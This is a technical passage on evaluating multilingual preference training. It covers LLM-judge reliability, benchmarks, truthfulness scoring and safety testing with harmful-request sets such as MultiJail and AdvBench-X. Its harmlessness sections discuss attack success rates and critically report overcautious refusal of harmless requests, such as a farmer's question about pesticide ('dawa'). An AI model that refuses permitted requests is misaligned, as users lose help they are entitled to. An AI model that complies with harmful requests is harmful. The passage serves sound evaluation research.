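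These low kappas overstate the disagreement between languages. All the answers were correct, so a good judge should accept nearly all of them, and kappa can be low despite high agreement when almost every verdict is the same. On one question-answering set, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14, which together imply about 96% agreement between any two languages. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) also measured accuracy on tasks with known answers, and its results are more worrying. Its base judge had kappas of 0.20 to 0.55 on six datasets and was right only 49–74% of the time.

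Both studies tested judgments of single answers, but choosing between two answers in the same language seems to be less sensitive to the language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), judges' scores for single answers varied more across languages than their choices within pairs did. One judge, a Qwen model, was right on 93.0% of chat pairs in English and 91.0% in Russian. These accuracies are inflated because they count ties as correct, and two reward models in the same test were seven points less accurate on safety pairs in Russian than in English. Still, net win rates within a language are safer evidence than average scores compared across languages.

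A judge's high accuracy on easy pairs of answers is weak evidence that it can rank close ones. *M-Prometheus* (2025) tested judges on the Arabic part of M-RewardBench, where GPT-4o was right on 96% of the ordinary chat pairs but only 67% of the harder ones. Models trained from the same checkpoint will often write similar answers, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate of how accurately a judge would compare them.

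People disagree about close pairs too. Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges' choices with those of real users in English, on answers from 20 popular models, and found a Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.17. If two outcomes were equally common, 0.17 would mean about 59% agreement. When the researchers labelled 200 French and English comparisons themselves, their kappa was 0.2. They claim that their judges beat this figure, but none of the judges in their English table does. A judge can be wrong about many individual prompts and still rank models correctly over hundreds of them, provided its errors don't favour one model.

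Evidence from low-resource languages is mixed. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, found a correlation of 0.78 between the average rating of three judges and that of three people, both overall and on its 100 low-resource items. Individual people's ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.71, but averaging removes much of the individual noise. In the Bashkir study, judges' and native speakers' ratings of language quality had a correlation of 0.16, which was not statistically significant, though the judges did better on grammar and coherence. Neither result directly measures how well judges choose between two helpful answers.

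Some teams don't check their LLM judge against people or reference labels in the languages where they most need to. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers, 23 of which included this check in at least one language. One of those 23 covered five languages but ran the check only in English. Eight papers had no such check, and three of those eight judged answers in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá.

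To validate a judge in Swahili, the team can start with the native-speaker labels it collected for the reward model. Those pairs came from the SFT checkpoint, though, and trained models may write longer answers or use more lists. The team should therefore add a random sample of pairs from the final models. Two native speakers label each pair without seeing the judge's verdict, and the team then checks:

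- whether the judge agrees with each speaker about as often as the speakers agree with each other
- whether the judge and the speakers favour the same model overall
- whether the judge's mistakes tend to favour longer answers, one model or one position

A panel of judges is a useful safeguard but not a substitute for this test. Fu and Liu took a majority vote of three open models. The vote was more consistent than the best of the three on two of five datasets for yes/no verdicts, and on none for grades. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 with one prompt, but only from 0.21 to 0.22 with another. Zhang and colleagues' two judges also gave different estimates of the size of the gains. The team can also keep a copy of an open-weight judge, whereas OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which several benchmarks relied on.

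### The main test sets

| Test set | Languages | Prompts | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| m-ArenaHard v2.0 | 23 | 498 per language, machine-translated from English | Judge compares pairs |
| Aya evaluation suite, Dolly part | 101 | 200 per language, machine-translated from English; people corrected some versions | Judge compares pairs |
| M-IFEval | English, French, Japanese, Spanish | Requests with conditions that a program can check | Rules, no judge |
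| Multilingual MT-Bench | English, German, Italian, Chinese, French, Spanish, Japanese | 80 two-turn dialogues per language, based on an English set | Judge gives each turn 1–10 |

m-ArenaHard is the hardest of the four. The current English original, Arena-Hard v2, has 500 difficult requests, such as software engineering and mathematics problems, and 250 creative writing prompts, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Zhang and colleagues used a newer multilingual version, 2.1, in eleven languages, including Irish, Maltese and Welsh. It also has 498 prompts per language, on coding, creative writing and mathematics. Prompts like these can separate strong models, but a model that wins on them may be better at debugging code and no better at advising a farmer. Results also can't be pooled across versions, because v0.1 contains a different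 set of 500 prompts.

The Aya suite covers far more languages, and its prompts are closer to everyday requests. Dang and colleagues used translations corrected by professional annotators for Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and uncorrected machine translations for the other languages. A gap between Hindi and Turkish results could therefore partly reflect the quality of the prompts. The suite's creators also avoided questions tied to a particular culture or place. This makes the languages easier to compare, but it means the suite can't test what a model knows about life in a specific country, such as Kenya.

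M-IFEval uses rules such as string matching to check whether an answer follows instructions. The strict score requires an exact match, while the loose score accepts small variations. Because there is no judge, judge bias can't affect the result. However, an answer can meet every condition and still give bad advice. M-IFEval covers only two of the twelve languages in the example design, English and Spanish, so the team would have to write similar checks for the other ten, such as whether an answer has exactly three numbered steps.

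Multilingual MT-Bench is the only one of the four built around a follow-up question, which tests whether a model can use what came earlier in a conversation. Judges score from 1 to 10 and may mark languages differently, so a 7.4 in Japanese and a 7.1 in German don't show that the model is better in Japanese. With only 80 dialogues per language, small differences between methods are also unreliable.

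### What a win rate misses

A high win rate can come mostly from answering in the right language. Suppose the SFT checkpoint answers 30 of 100 Swahili prompts in English, and the trained model always answers in Swahili. The trained model wins 27 of those 30 comparisons and splits the other 70 evenly. Its net win rate is +24 overall but zero on the 70 prompts that both models answered in Swahili.

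A language-identification program can check every answer sentence by sentence, to catch those that switch language partway through. It should ignore code and quotations, and a native speaker should check a sample because the program can confuse closely related languages. The team can report the share of answers in the right language, along with the net win rate on all prompts and on those where both models used the right language. The second win rate leaves out prompts where either model used the wrong language, so it can't replace the first.

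Unnatural phrasing is harder to detect. The Bashkir result suggests that judges can be poor at rating language quality even when they recognize grammatical text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes another known problem, a bias towards text with low perplexity, meaning text the judge can easily predict. A judge trained on a lot of translated Swahili might therefore prefer answers that sound translated. Native speakers should say separately which answer in each pair is more useful and which sounds more natural. A single overall choice would hide the disagreement over the two maize answers, one natural and the other more complete.

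Preference training can also damage abilities that helpfulness prompts don't test. Dang and colleagues checked for this with mMMLU, a multilingual multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in languages that include Swahili and Bengali. On mMMLU, the starting model scored 48.2%, compared with 48.5% after DPO and 48.0% after RL. On MGSM, it scored 36.6%, compared with 36.1% after DPO and 35.1% after RL. MGSM has 250 problems per language, so the 1.5-point drop after RL is about four problems per language.

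Zhang and colleagues found that SFT on translated answers lowered their smaller model's average score in Italian by 11.3 points on EuroEval, a suite of 32 datasets in seven languages that covers reading, knowledge and common-sense reasoning. The team should run such tests before and after training and report each language separately, since a stable average across languages could hide a large loss in one of them.

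### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor main metric

Training software often reports how many held-out preference pairs the policy ranks correctly. For DPO and IPO, this usually means the share of pairs with a log-ratio margin above zero. This metric takes little compute and needs no judge, but it measures how the policy scores two given texts rather than what the policy writes. The margin can grow while both texts become less likely, so a policy can rank every pair correctly and still give users answers worse than either text.

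The metric also treats the four methods differently. DPO and IPO train directly on the margin, while RL does not use the pairs and rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains only on winning answers. Best-of-n leaves the weights unchanged, so its margin is zero on every pair and its accuracy is meaningless, even if its answers are much better than the checkpoint's. Using plain log-probabilities instead of the margin doesn't help, because best-of-n would then get the same accuracy as the SFT checkpoint.

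*CAPO* shows how far pair accuracy and helpfulness can diverge. The paper proposes a variant of DPO that ranked about 16% more held-out pairs correctly than DPO, on average across eight languages. On multilingual MT-Bench, the variant averaged 7.40, compared with 7.09 for DPO. On M-IFEval's strict score, its difference from DPO ranged from −0.01 in Spanish to +0.06 in Japanese. In German, the variant had the best pair accuracy but scored 7.07 on MT-Bench, below the untrained model's 7.43. This may be partly because the pairs were translations and MT-Bench consists of conversations.

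Pair accuracy is still useful for finding faults. If a model trained with DPO ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly in English and 50% in Swahili, it has probably learned little from the Swahili pairs, and the team should check the labels on those pairs before running a full evaluation.

### A minimum set of measurements

For each of the twelve languages, the team should report at least:

- wins, ties and losses against the SFT checkpoint, with both answer orders, and the net win rate with and without length control
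- the average length of the answers and the share in the right language
- the share of simple instructions followed, checked by rules
- scores on a knowledge test and a reasoning test before and after training
- results from a small study with native speakers

m-ArenaHard and the Aya prompts can supply the judged comparisons, with the Aya prompts filling in for languages that m-ArenaHard lacks. Both rely on translated English prompts, so native speakers should write the prompts for the human study. A Kenyan farmer might ask which maize varieties suit her district, a question that a translated set is unlikely to contain.

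About 100 prompts per language are enough for a useful check. Lushtaku and colleagues also require at least 100 comparisons to test a judge in a language. The speakers should compare the two arms that matter most to the decision, such as the leading method and the cheapest alternative. If two speakers label every pair and spend three minutes on each, the work takes ten hours per language, or 120 hours for all twelve.

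A study of this size can show whether speakers clearly prefer the method that the judge rated higher, but it can't rank six methods or detect small differences. If speakers clearly prefer the other method, the team should trust them over the judge and collect more human labels before naming a winner in that language.

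## Measuring truthfulness and harmlessness across languages

A fluent answer can win a helpfulness comparison even if it contains a false claim or the model should have refused to give it. Truthfulness and harmlessness therefore need separate tests. However, a model can score well on many of these tests by giving no useful answer.

### TruthfulQA and its translations

The best-known test of truthfulness is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. It has 817 English questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. One is about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, which in fact pass through the body. A model that imitates human writing may repeat such misconceptions.

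In the multiple-choice form, the model doesn't write anything. The tester calculates the probability it gives to each listed answer. In the version called MC1, only one answer is true, and the model gets the point if that answer has the highest probability. MC2 lists several true and false answers and uses the score

MC2 = total probability of the true answers / total probability of all listed answers

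If the true answers have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, and the false ones 0.04 and 0.02, the score is 40%.

Neither version can compare all four preference methods, because best-of-n doesn't change the model's probabilities. Each extra token lowers the probability of a whole answer, so a short false answer can score higher than a long true one, and the difference in length may vary by language.

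In the free-answer form, the model writes a sentence or two, and a person or a judge model rates the answer separately for truth and informativeness. This works for every method, but the judge must be reliable on the facts as well as in the language, and the team should validate it the same way as a helpfulness judge.

*Truth Knows No Language* (2025) provides professional translations of TruthfulQA into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. The study found that judge models' ratings of free-form answers matched human ratings better than multiple-choice scores did. Models also did better on questions about universal knowledge than on those whose answers depend on place or time. *Uhura* (2024) provides human translations of TruthfulQA into six African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu.

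Even a good translation keeps the weaknesses of the original questions. Some answers have gone out of date since 2021. Many questions concern American law, politics or folklore, and a Swahili speaker in Kenya may never have heard the misconceptions they test.

The questions have also been public for years, so pretraining data probably contain both the questions and their answers, mostly in English. A model may look less truthful in Swahili only because it hasn't memorized the Swahili version. Preference data can also contain test questions. UltraFeedback took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, so a team that trains on it or on a translation of it should remove those prompts first.

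### Local knowledge

A model can answer general questions correctly, such as whether watermelon seeds are harmful, and still invent local facts, such as the date when the long rains start in western Kenya. MultiLoKo, a 2025 benchmark, tests local knowledge with 500 questions in each of 31 languages. The questions are written separately for each language and cover topics that matter to its speakers. INCLUDE, from 2024, draws multiple-choice questions from local exams in 44 languages.

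MultiLoKo covers all twelve languages in the example design except Swahili. INCLUDE also lacks Swahili, so the team would need Kenyan or Tanzanian speakers to write a set of Swahili questions. They should choose questions with short answers that others can check, and record the date of any answer that may change.

Preference training probably teaches a model few new facts about Kenya, but it can change how readily the model answers. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones, and INCLUDE's multiple-choice format normally gives the model no way to decline.

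### Counting declined answers

TruthfulQA's free-answer form counts a reply such as "I have no comment" as truthful, because it makes no false claim. Suppose the SFT checkpoint and two trained models answer the same 100 questions in Swahili:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Truthful, counting declined answers | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
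| Model A | 30 | 20 | 50 | 80% | 60% |
| Model B | 55 | 15 | 30 | 85% | 79% |

Model A is no more accurate than the checkpoint on the questions it answers, but its truthfulness score is 20 points higher because it declines half the questions at random. Model B's improvement is real because it mostly declines questions that the checkpoint got wrong. The two models' truthfulness scores differ by only five points.

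Lin, Hilton and Evans guard against this by also reporting the share of answers that are both true and informative. That share is 60% for the checkpoint, 30% for model A and 55% for model B. This shows the problem with model A, but it also ranks model B below the checkpoint, even though model B makes fewer than half as many errors.

A single score has to set a price on errors:

score = correct answers − k · wrong answers

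With k = 1, the checkpoint scores 20, model A 10 and model B 40. Declining at random beats answering everything only if k is above 1.5, that is, if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That may be true of questions about pesticide doses but not of questions about football. The team should publish the three counts so that readers can calculate scores with their own value of k.

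A fourth count, of unintelligible answers, is useful in languages the model writes badly. Counting these answers as false claims or sensible refusals would hide the model's poor command of the language.

### What attack success rate counts

The usual measure of harmlessness is the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = harmful requests that receive a harmful answer / all harmful requests

A lower attack success rate is better, but studies differ on whether unintelligible or off-topic answers count as successful attacks. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) use GPT-4o to sort answers into three groups: safe, unsafe, and unintelligible or off-topic. Both count every answer outside the safe group as a successful attack. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and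 Lipani, 2026) counts only harmful answers.

The choice of definition can change a result greatly. One model that Qin and colleagues trained has an ASR of 63.8% in Swahili, but this includes the 57.1% of its answers that were unintelligible or off-topic. Only 6.7% were unsafe. By the narrower definition, the model is fairly safe in Swahili, although it is useless for most of these requests. Among the answers that GPT-4o could classify as safe or unsafe, 15.6% were unsafe.

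A model that writes only nonsense in Swahili has an ASR of 0% under the narrow definition and 100% under the broad one. Neither figure can be used to predict what would happen if its Swahili improved. Reporting the three groups separately avoids this problem and lets readers calculate the ASR under either definition.

These are the main sets of harmful requests in the three studies:

| Test set | Languages | Requests per language | Source of the non-English requests |
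|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | 315 | Native speakers translated them |
| Translated PKU-SafeRLHF | Same ten as MultiJail | 500 | GPT-4o translated them |
| AdvBench-X | Seven used in *MPO*: English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili | About 500 | People translated them |
| RefusEU test set | English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian, Latvian | 1,400 | Language models wrote them in each language |

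Qin and colleagues built the translated PKU-SafeRLHF set from an English dataset. They kept only requests for which both recorded answers were clearly unsafe, then sampled 500. GPT-5.5 classified 481 of the English versions as harmful, 4 as harmless and 15 as ambiguous. About 4% of the requests may therefore not deserve a refusal, so a model that answers a few of them isn't necessarily unsafe.

MultiJail covers seven of the twelve languages in the example design. XSafety, an easier set of 2,800 professionally translated prompts in each of ten languages, adds Spanish, Russian and Hindi, but Turkish and Indonesian would still need new translations. Translated prompts can also miss harms specific to a place, such as a slur used only in Kenyan politics, because the people who wrote the English originals may not have thought of them.

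Automatic safety judges can also be less accurate outside English. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 3 8B, one of the classifiers that Krasnodębska and colleagues used. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed harms and false alarms, was 79.7 on a set of moderation examples in English and 74.6 on a Bengali translation of them.

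### Wrong refusals

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, which is a perfect score. To catch this, every set of harmful requests needs a matching set of harmless ones, and the team should report how often the model refuses the harmless requests.

XSTest, an English test from 2023, contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Translating such prompts doesn't always work, because the resemblance often depends on a word with two meanings. Swahili has ambiguous words of its own, such as *dawa*, which can mean medicine or pesticide. If a farmer asks which *dawa* kills the weevils in her maize, a model that has seen the word mainly in warnings about overdoses might treat the question as harmful. Native speakers should therefore write some of the harmless prompts.

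Suppose model A refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests in Swahili and 40 of 100 harmless ones, while model B refuses 94 of the harmful requests and 5 of the harmless ones. Model A has the lower attack success rate (ASR), but the difference between its two refusal rates is 58 percentage points, against 89 for model B. A model that refuses at random would have a difference of about zero. The difference shouldn't replace the two rates, because the harm from four additional dangerous answers may outweigh the inconvenience of 35 wrong refusals.

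The two refusal rates can also vary by language within one model. If a model refuses most requests in Swahili but few in English, as one did in *PowerBench*, a low Swahili ASR is weak evidence that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Training data can encourage a model to refuse harmless requests. In RefusEU's training pairs, the chosen answer always refuses and the rejected one always complies, so a model can fit every pair by learning to refuse everything. This no longer works if the data also includes harmless requests for which the chosen answer is helpful and the rejected one is a refusal.

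ASR also doesn't detect refusals in the wrong language. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had an ASR of at most 2% in each of their twelve languages, but it almost always replied with the same English sentence. A Latvian speaker who receives that reply gets no harmful advice but may not understand why the model won't help.

### DPO and its relatives on harmful requests

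Qin and colleagues compared several preference methods on four models. The training requests came from XSafety and were only in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. For DPO and related methods, GPT-4o wrote one safe and one unsafe answer to each request, so all the pairs were off-policy. The SFT models were trained on only the safe answers.

The team also proposed a method of its own, *self-distillation*, in which one model acts as both teacher and student:

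1. The student receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the Bengali request, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.
3. Training moves the student's probability for each next token towards the teacher's.

This method needs translated requests but no written answers. The student writes the training responses in the on-policy version, and the teacher writes them in the off-policy version. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) on MultiJail, counting unintelligible answers as successful attacks. The averages cover all ten languages.

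| Method | Qwen-3-8B average | Qwen Swahili | Qwen Javanese | Llama-3-8B average | Llama Swahili | Llama Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.7% | 94.9% | 19.7% | 21.2% | 69.5% | 39.4% |
| SFT | 17.1% | 96.2% | 35.9% | 8.5% | 50.8% | 6.4% |
| DPO | 19.5% | 94.9% | 23.2% | 8.4% | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| KTO | 18.7% | 95.6% | 21.3% | 7.0% | 43.8% | 5.4% |
| ORPO | 19.1% | 95.2% | 21.0% | 11.1% | 77.5% | 1.3% |
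| SimPO | 19.3% | 94.3% | 23.5% | 11.1% | 77.1% | 7.6% |
| MPO | 12.4% | 72.4% | 22.9% | 11.8% | 14.9% | 22.2% |
| Self-distillation, on-policy | 10.0% | 67.6% | 16.8% | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

(KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. MPO is the method of Zhao and colleagues.)

On Qwen-3-8B, DPO lowered the average ASR by only 2.2 points. The drop was larger in Bengali, a training language, where the ASR fell from 22.2% to 15.6%. The Swahili ASR didn't change, and it contributes about 9.5 points to the average both before and after DPO. Excluding Swahili, the average fell from 13.5% to 11.1%.

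The failure in Swahili probably stems more from the models' weak Swahili than from a tendency to comply with harmful requests. Qin and colleagues report that unintelligible answers are specific to the Qwen models in Swahili. In one of their examples, the original model and the DPO model both misread a harmful request as a question about wedding money, then kept repeating the same few Swahili words. Safety pairs in four other languages can't be expected to fix this weakness in Swahili.

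DPO raised ASR in Javanese from 19.7% to 23.2%, but that is only eleven more requests out of 315, and the same model's Javanese ASR fell by one point on the translated PKU-SafeRLHF set. SFT's rise to 35.9% is harder to dismiss, although its Javanese ASR also fell on the translated set, from 18.0% to 16.6%.

DPO had a much larger effect on Llama-3-8B, cutting its average ASR from 21.2% to 8.4% and its Javanese ASR from 39.4% to 6.7%, even though Javanese wasn't in the training data. Swahili ASR fell from 69.5% to 53.3% on MultiJail but rose slightly on the translated set, from 65.2% to 68.2%. DPO's effect on safety in low-resource languages therefore varies, even within one model.

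The gains on Llama-3 also came with lower scores on a multilingual knowledge test, where the model's average fell from 48.2% to 41.5% after DPO and to 17.7% after SFT. In Swahili, the DPO model scored 17.4%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. Its Swahili mathematics score rose from 30.4% to 34.8%, so the low knowledge score wasn't simply due to a loss of Swahili. rDPO, a variant of DPO for noisy labels, had a lower MultiJail average (6.1%) than DPO and would look better on ASR alone, but its knowledge score dropped to 22.9%.

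On safety, SFT roughly matched DPO for Llama-3 and outperformed it for Qwen-3. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the same loss as SFT, but it trains on the model's own best answers, while these SFT runs trained on GPT-4o's. The result is therefore only weak evidence that rejection sampling could work for safety.

DPO's benefit also depended heavily on which model wrote the answer pairs. DPO lowered the Qwen-3-8B model's average on the translated set from 22.1% to 18.9% when GPT-4o wrote the pairs, but only to 21.3% when Qwen3-32B wrote them.

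Self-distillation had the lowest averages, and extra compute doesn't explain its lead. When each method had 30 minutes on one GPU, self-distillation reached 11.0% on Qwen-3 and 2.7% on Llama-3, while DPO reached 20.5% and 11.1%. Part of self-distillation's lead may come from using the English version of each request in a way that DPO doesn't.

GPT-4o wrote the DPO pairs, translated one test set and judged the answers, so Qin and colleagues repeated the judging on that set with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. Self-distillation stayed well ahead of DPO, but other rankings changed. On Llama-3, KTO had a lower attack success rate than rDPO when GPT-4o was the judge (5.1% against 6.4%), but a higher one when GPT-5.5 was the judge (2.4% against 1.4%).

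### DPO against IPO

Only Zhao and colleagues tested IPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 100 preference pairs in each of seven languages, a very small dataset. The chosen answer was the model's own English refusal, and the rejected one came from PKU-SafeRLHF. Google Translate then supplied both in the other six languages. These are the ASRs on MultiJail:

| Method | Llama average | Llama Bengali | Llama Swahili | Gemma average | Gemma Bengali | Gemma Swahili |
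|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.9% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 11.0% | 20.3% | 14.6% |
| DPO | 14.7% | 22.9% | 37.1% | 10.6% | 23.8% | 13.3% |
| IPO | 19.1% | 36.5% | 38.7% | 11.1% | 18.4% | 14.9% |
| MPO | 6.0% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 16.5% | 7.9% |

The averages cover English, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. DPO led IPO by 4.5 points on Llama, mostly because of Bengali and Korean, and by less than half a point on Gemma. In Bengali, however, IPO led by 5.4 points on Gemma. The two methods were also close on AdvBench-X. On Llama, DPO averaged 5.4% and IPO 6.7%, and on Gemma, DPO averaged 2.7% and IPO 3.8%.

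The study tuned DPO and IPO about equally, choosing from five learning rates and one to three passes over the data for both, with three values of beta for DPO and four for IPO. DPO therefore has a modest lead here, though neither method improved results much in Swahili. Two models and 700 pairs aren't enough to show that DPO is generally better for safety.

### The reward gap between languages

Zhao and colleagues developed MPO after noticing a pattern in models that had already had safety training. They gave each model a harmful request with a safe answer and an unsafe one, and calculated what they call the *reward gap*:

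g = log π(safe answer | request)/T_safe − log π(unsafe answer | request)/T_unsafe

T is the number of tokens in the answer. The gap needs no reward model, despite its name. In English, the gap for Llama 3.1 was 1.58 nats per token, so a typical token in the safe answer was about 4.9 times as probable as one in the unsafe answer. In Bengali, the gap was 0.04, so a typical token in the safe answer was only 4% more probable.

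Each cell below gives the average gap, followed by the ASR, for 100 requests:

| Model | English | Arabic | Chinese | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.58; 9% | 0.60; 15% | 0.36; 22% | 0.29; 50% | 0.04; 55% | 0.05; 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.32; 0% | 0.76; 4% | 0.69; 9% | 0.44; 14% | 0.42; 24% | 0.41; 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.87; 13% | 0.78; 20% | 1.81; 9% | 0.69; 21% | 0.14; 69% | 0.20; 98% |

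In Gemma, ranking the languages by reward gap gives the same order as ranking them by safety, and in the other two models the two orders nearly match. But a model's general skill in a language could affect both the reward gap and safety, so the pattern alone doesn't show that widening the gap would make the model safer.

The log-ratio margin, which DPO and IPO train on, didn't follow the pattern. For Llama 3.1, it was higher in Bengali (32.2) than in English (27.0), although Bengali had six times the ASR. Zhao and colleagues suggest three reasons: the margin doesn't directly match the probabilities that determine what a model writes, it isn't corrected for length, and they had to use the base model as the reference because the SFT checkpoint isn't public. A team with its own SFT checkpoint could test whether a better reference helps.

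MPO trains the model to match its English gap in the other languages. Its main loss is

L = E[(β · g_target language − g_English)²]

where the English gap comes from a frozen copy of the model. A second term keeps the model's internal representations of English requests close to the original ones. Like IPO, MPO uses a squared error with a target, but the target differs from pair to pair and reflects what the model already does in English.

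Changing the training target provides better evidence than the correlation. Llama's average ASR on MultiJail was 31.9% before training. It fell to 6.0% after training towards the English gap and to 17.0% with the smaller Arabic gap, but rose to 58.2% with the Bengali gap. Removing the length correction raised ASR to 45.1%. MPO had little effect on helpfulness, as the average MT-Bench score in the six target languages went from 4.81 to 4.92.

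MPO's advantage was less consistent when another team, Qin and colleagues, tested it. Its average attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail was lower than DPO's on only one of four models, Qwen-3-8B. On the translated PKU-SafeRLHF set, it did better than DPO on three of the four. In Swahili, it did far better than DPO on three models, including Llama-3, where its MultiJail ASR was 14.9% against DPO's 53.3%. On Llama-3, however, it did worse than DPO in Bengali and Javanese, with an ASR of 22.2% in both. The training data differed from those in the original study, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

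### Safety data in one language or many

Krasnodębska and colleagues used DPO throughout and changed the languages in the training data. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B whose refusals other developers had removed, so almost all the safety they measured came from the new training. The table gives ASRs on RefusEU for all twelve languages, with the average for the six lower-resource ones (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian) in brackets.

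| Training languages | Pairs | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% (59.0%) | 67.9% (68.7%) |
| English | 2,889 | 2.5% (3.3%) | 5.1% (9.1%) |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% (3.9%) | 2.9% (5.2%) |
| All twelve, in equal parts | 34,668 | 3.5% (6.0%) | 0.5% (0.8%) |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% (2.9%) | 2.0% (2.9%) |

Krasnodębska and colleagues write that balanced data gave the lowest ASR on both models, but their results support this only for the 70B model. On the 8B model, balanced data had the highest average ASR of the four mixes, and English-only data did better.

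However, the 8B model's low ASR after English-only training is partly misleading, because the share of its answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model almost always answered in the right language, but its ASR in Slovenian was 19.8% after English-only training, compared with 1.5% after balanced training.

The balanced mix also has twelve times as many pairs as the English one. A separate experiment controls for size by training the 8B model on 2,889 pairs in one language at a time. English pairs gave an average ASR of 2.5% across the twelve test languages, French pairs 3.5% and Latvian pairs 20.8%. After training on Latvian alone, the ASR was 8.1% in Latvian but 35.0% in English. Safety training seems to transfer better from a language the model knows well.

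### The methods still untested

None of the three studies tested RLHF or rejection sampling, and Qin and colleagues and Krasnodębska and colleagues also left out IPO. Predictions for the missing methods depend mainly on the reward model. Suppose 57% of a model's answers to harmful Swahili requests are unsafe, and samples for the same request are independent. If the reward model always scored safe answers higher, best-of-8 would return an unsafe answer only when all eight samples were unsafe, about 1.1% of the time. If it always scored unsafe answers higher, as one reward model did for a request in Bodo, best-of-8 would return an unsafe answer 99.9% of the time.

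Real samples aren't independent, because a model that complies with a request once will often comply again, so best-of-8 would help less than this even with a perfect reward model. The effect of RLHF is harder to predict because it changes the model as well as choosing among its answers. Best-of-n would be the easiest missing method to add, since it needs no further training of the language model and can use the same harmful and harmless requests.

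## Telling a real difference from noise

A different set of 200 Swahili questions or a second training run would have produced a slightly different net win rate. Before the team says one method beats another, it needs to know how large these chance differences usually are.

### One result and its margin of error

Suppose a trained model wins 54.4% and loses 35.8% of its comparisons on 200 prompts in one language. (These are the average rates for the best RL model of Dang and colleagues against its starting model.) Each win scores +1, each tie 0 and each loss −1, so the net win rate is the mean score:

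d = w − l = 0.544 − 0.358 = 0.186

The variance of a single score is the mean of the squared scores minus the square of the mean. Wins and losses both square to one, so the standard error of d is

SE = √[(w + l − d²)/n] = √[(0.902 − 0.035)/200] = 0.066

The net win rate is therefore 18.6 points with a standard error of 6.6. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 6 to 32 points. Training almost certainly helped in this language, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

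The same formula gives the smallest difference a test set can reliably detect. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 18 points with 200 prompts. Detecting a true difference of five points with the same probability would take about 2,800 prompts.

Averaging over L languages reduces the error, but by less than it seems if every language uses translations of the same prompts:

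SE of the average = (SE/√L) · √[1 + (L − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the scores of two translations of one prompt. With 23 languages, the standard error falls to 1.4 points if there is no correlation, but only to 3.2 if ρ = 0.2. At that correlation, adding more languages could never bring it below 2.9, because the study would still have only 200 different questions.

The correlation of 0.2 is assumed, but plausible. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error on MGSM, which has 250 problems in ten languages. It was 0.86 points when all 2,500 items were treated as independent and 1.62 when translations of the same problem were grouped, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations. That figure is for one model's accuracy, and the correlation between verdicts comparing two models could be lower because a hard question is hard for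 both.

The team can average each source prompt's scores over all the languages, which leaves 200 numbers, and divide their standard deviation by √200. This gives a standard error that already includes the correlation between a prompt's scores in different languages, so the team doesn't have to guess it.

A test set of 200 prompts per language can support a claim about the average over many languages but rarely one about a single language. For example, Dang and colleagues' RL model trained on the largest dataset had net win rates ranging from 7 points in French to 36 in Hindi. The standard deviation across languages was 7.4 points, but sampling noise would produce about 6.6 even if the model had improved equally in all of them.

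### Comparing methods on the same prompts

If two methods each face the SFT checkpoint on the same prompts, their results will tend to rise and fall together. Both will probably win where the checkpoint's answer was bad. A paired analysis uses this by subtracting one method's score from the other's on each prompt before averaging. The standard error of the difference is

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

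where r is the correlation between the two methods' scores. If both errors are 6.6 points, treating the results as unrelated gives 9.3, while pairing with r = 0.5 gives 6.6. Without pairing, the team would need twice as many prompts to get the same precision.

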